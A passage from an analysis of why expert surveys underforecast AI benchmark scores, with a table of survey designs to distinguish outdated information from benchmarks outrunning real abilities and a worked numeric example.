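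Better information would not have removed all of the error. Ajeya Cotra of METR was about as close to the data as anyone, yet she soon found her January forecast too conservative. o3 surprised Bengio even though he had access to more reviewers than almost anyone. Part of what looks like ignorance in the survey is probably the ordinary difficulty of predicting a trend that has recently become steeper.

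### How to tell which explanation is right

The two explanations lead to different predictions about how experts would answer other questions.

| What to ask or do | If experts have old information | If benchmarks outrun real abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for today's best score before revealing it | Answers are too low | Answers are about right |
| Show recent results to half the panel, chosen at random | That half forecasts much higher scores | Forecasts barely change |
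| Ask for forecasts of real work as well as benchmarks | Both are too low | Only the benchmark forecasts are too low |

The first two could easily be added to the institute's next survey. The third needs a measure of real work that someone will publish on a known date. The AI's success rate on OpenAI's own research tasks could serve, provided the company keeps publishing it and its employees don't start giving the AI harder tasks. Repeating METR's programming trial would provide better evidence but would take months.

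Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the size of each effect would matter. Suppose the score turns out to be 40%, and the half of the panel that saw recent results forecasts 30% while the uninformed half forecasts 14%. Old information would then account for 16 points of the uninformed half's 26-point error, and everything else would account for the other 10.

The institute would have to show people the results but not one another's answers. In its study of the biology trial, they saw both.
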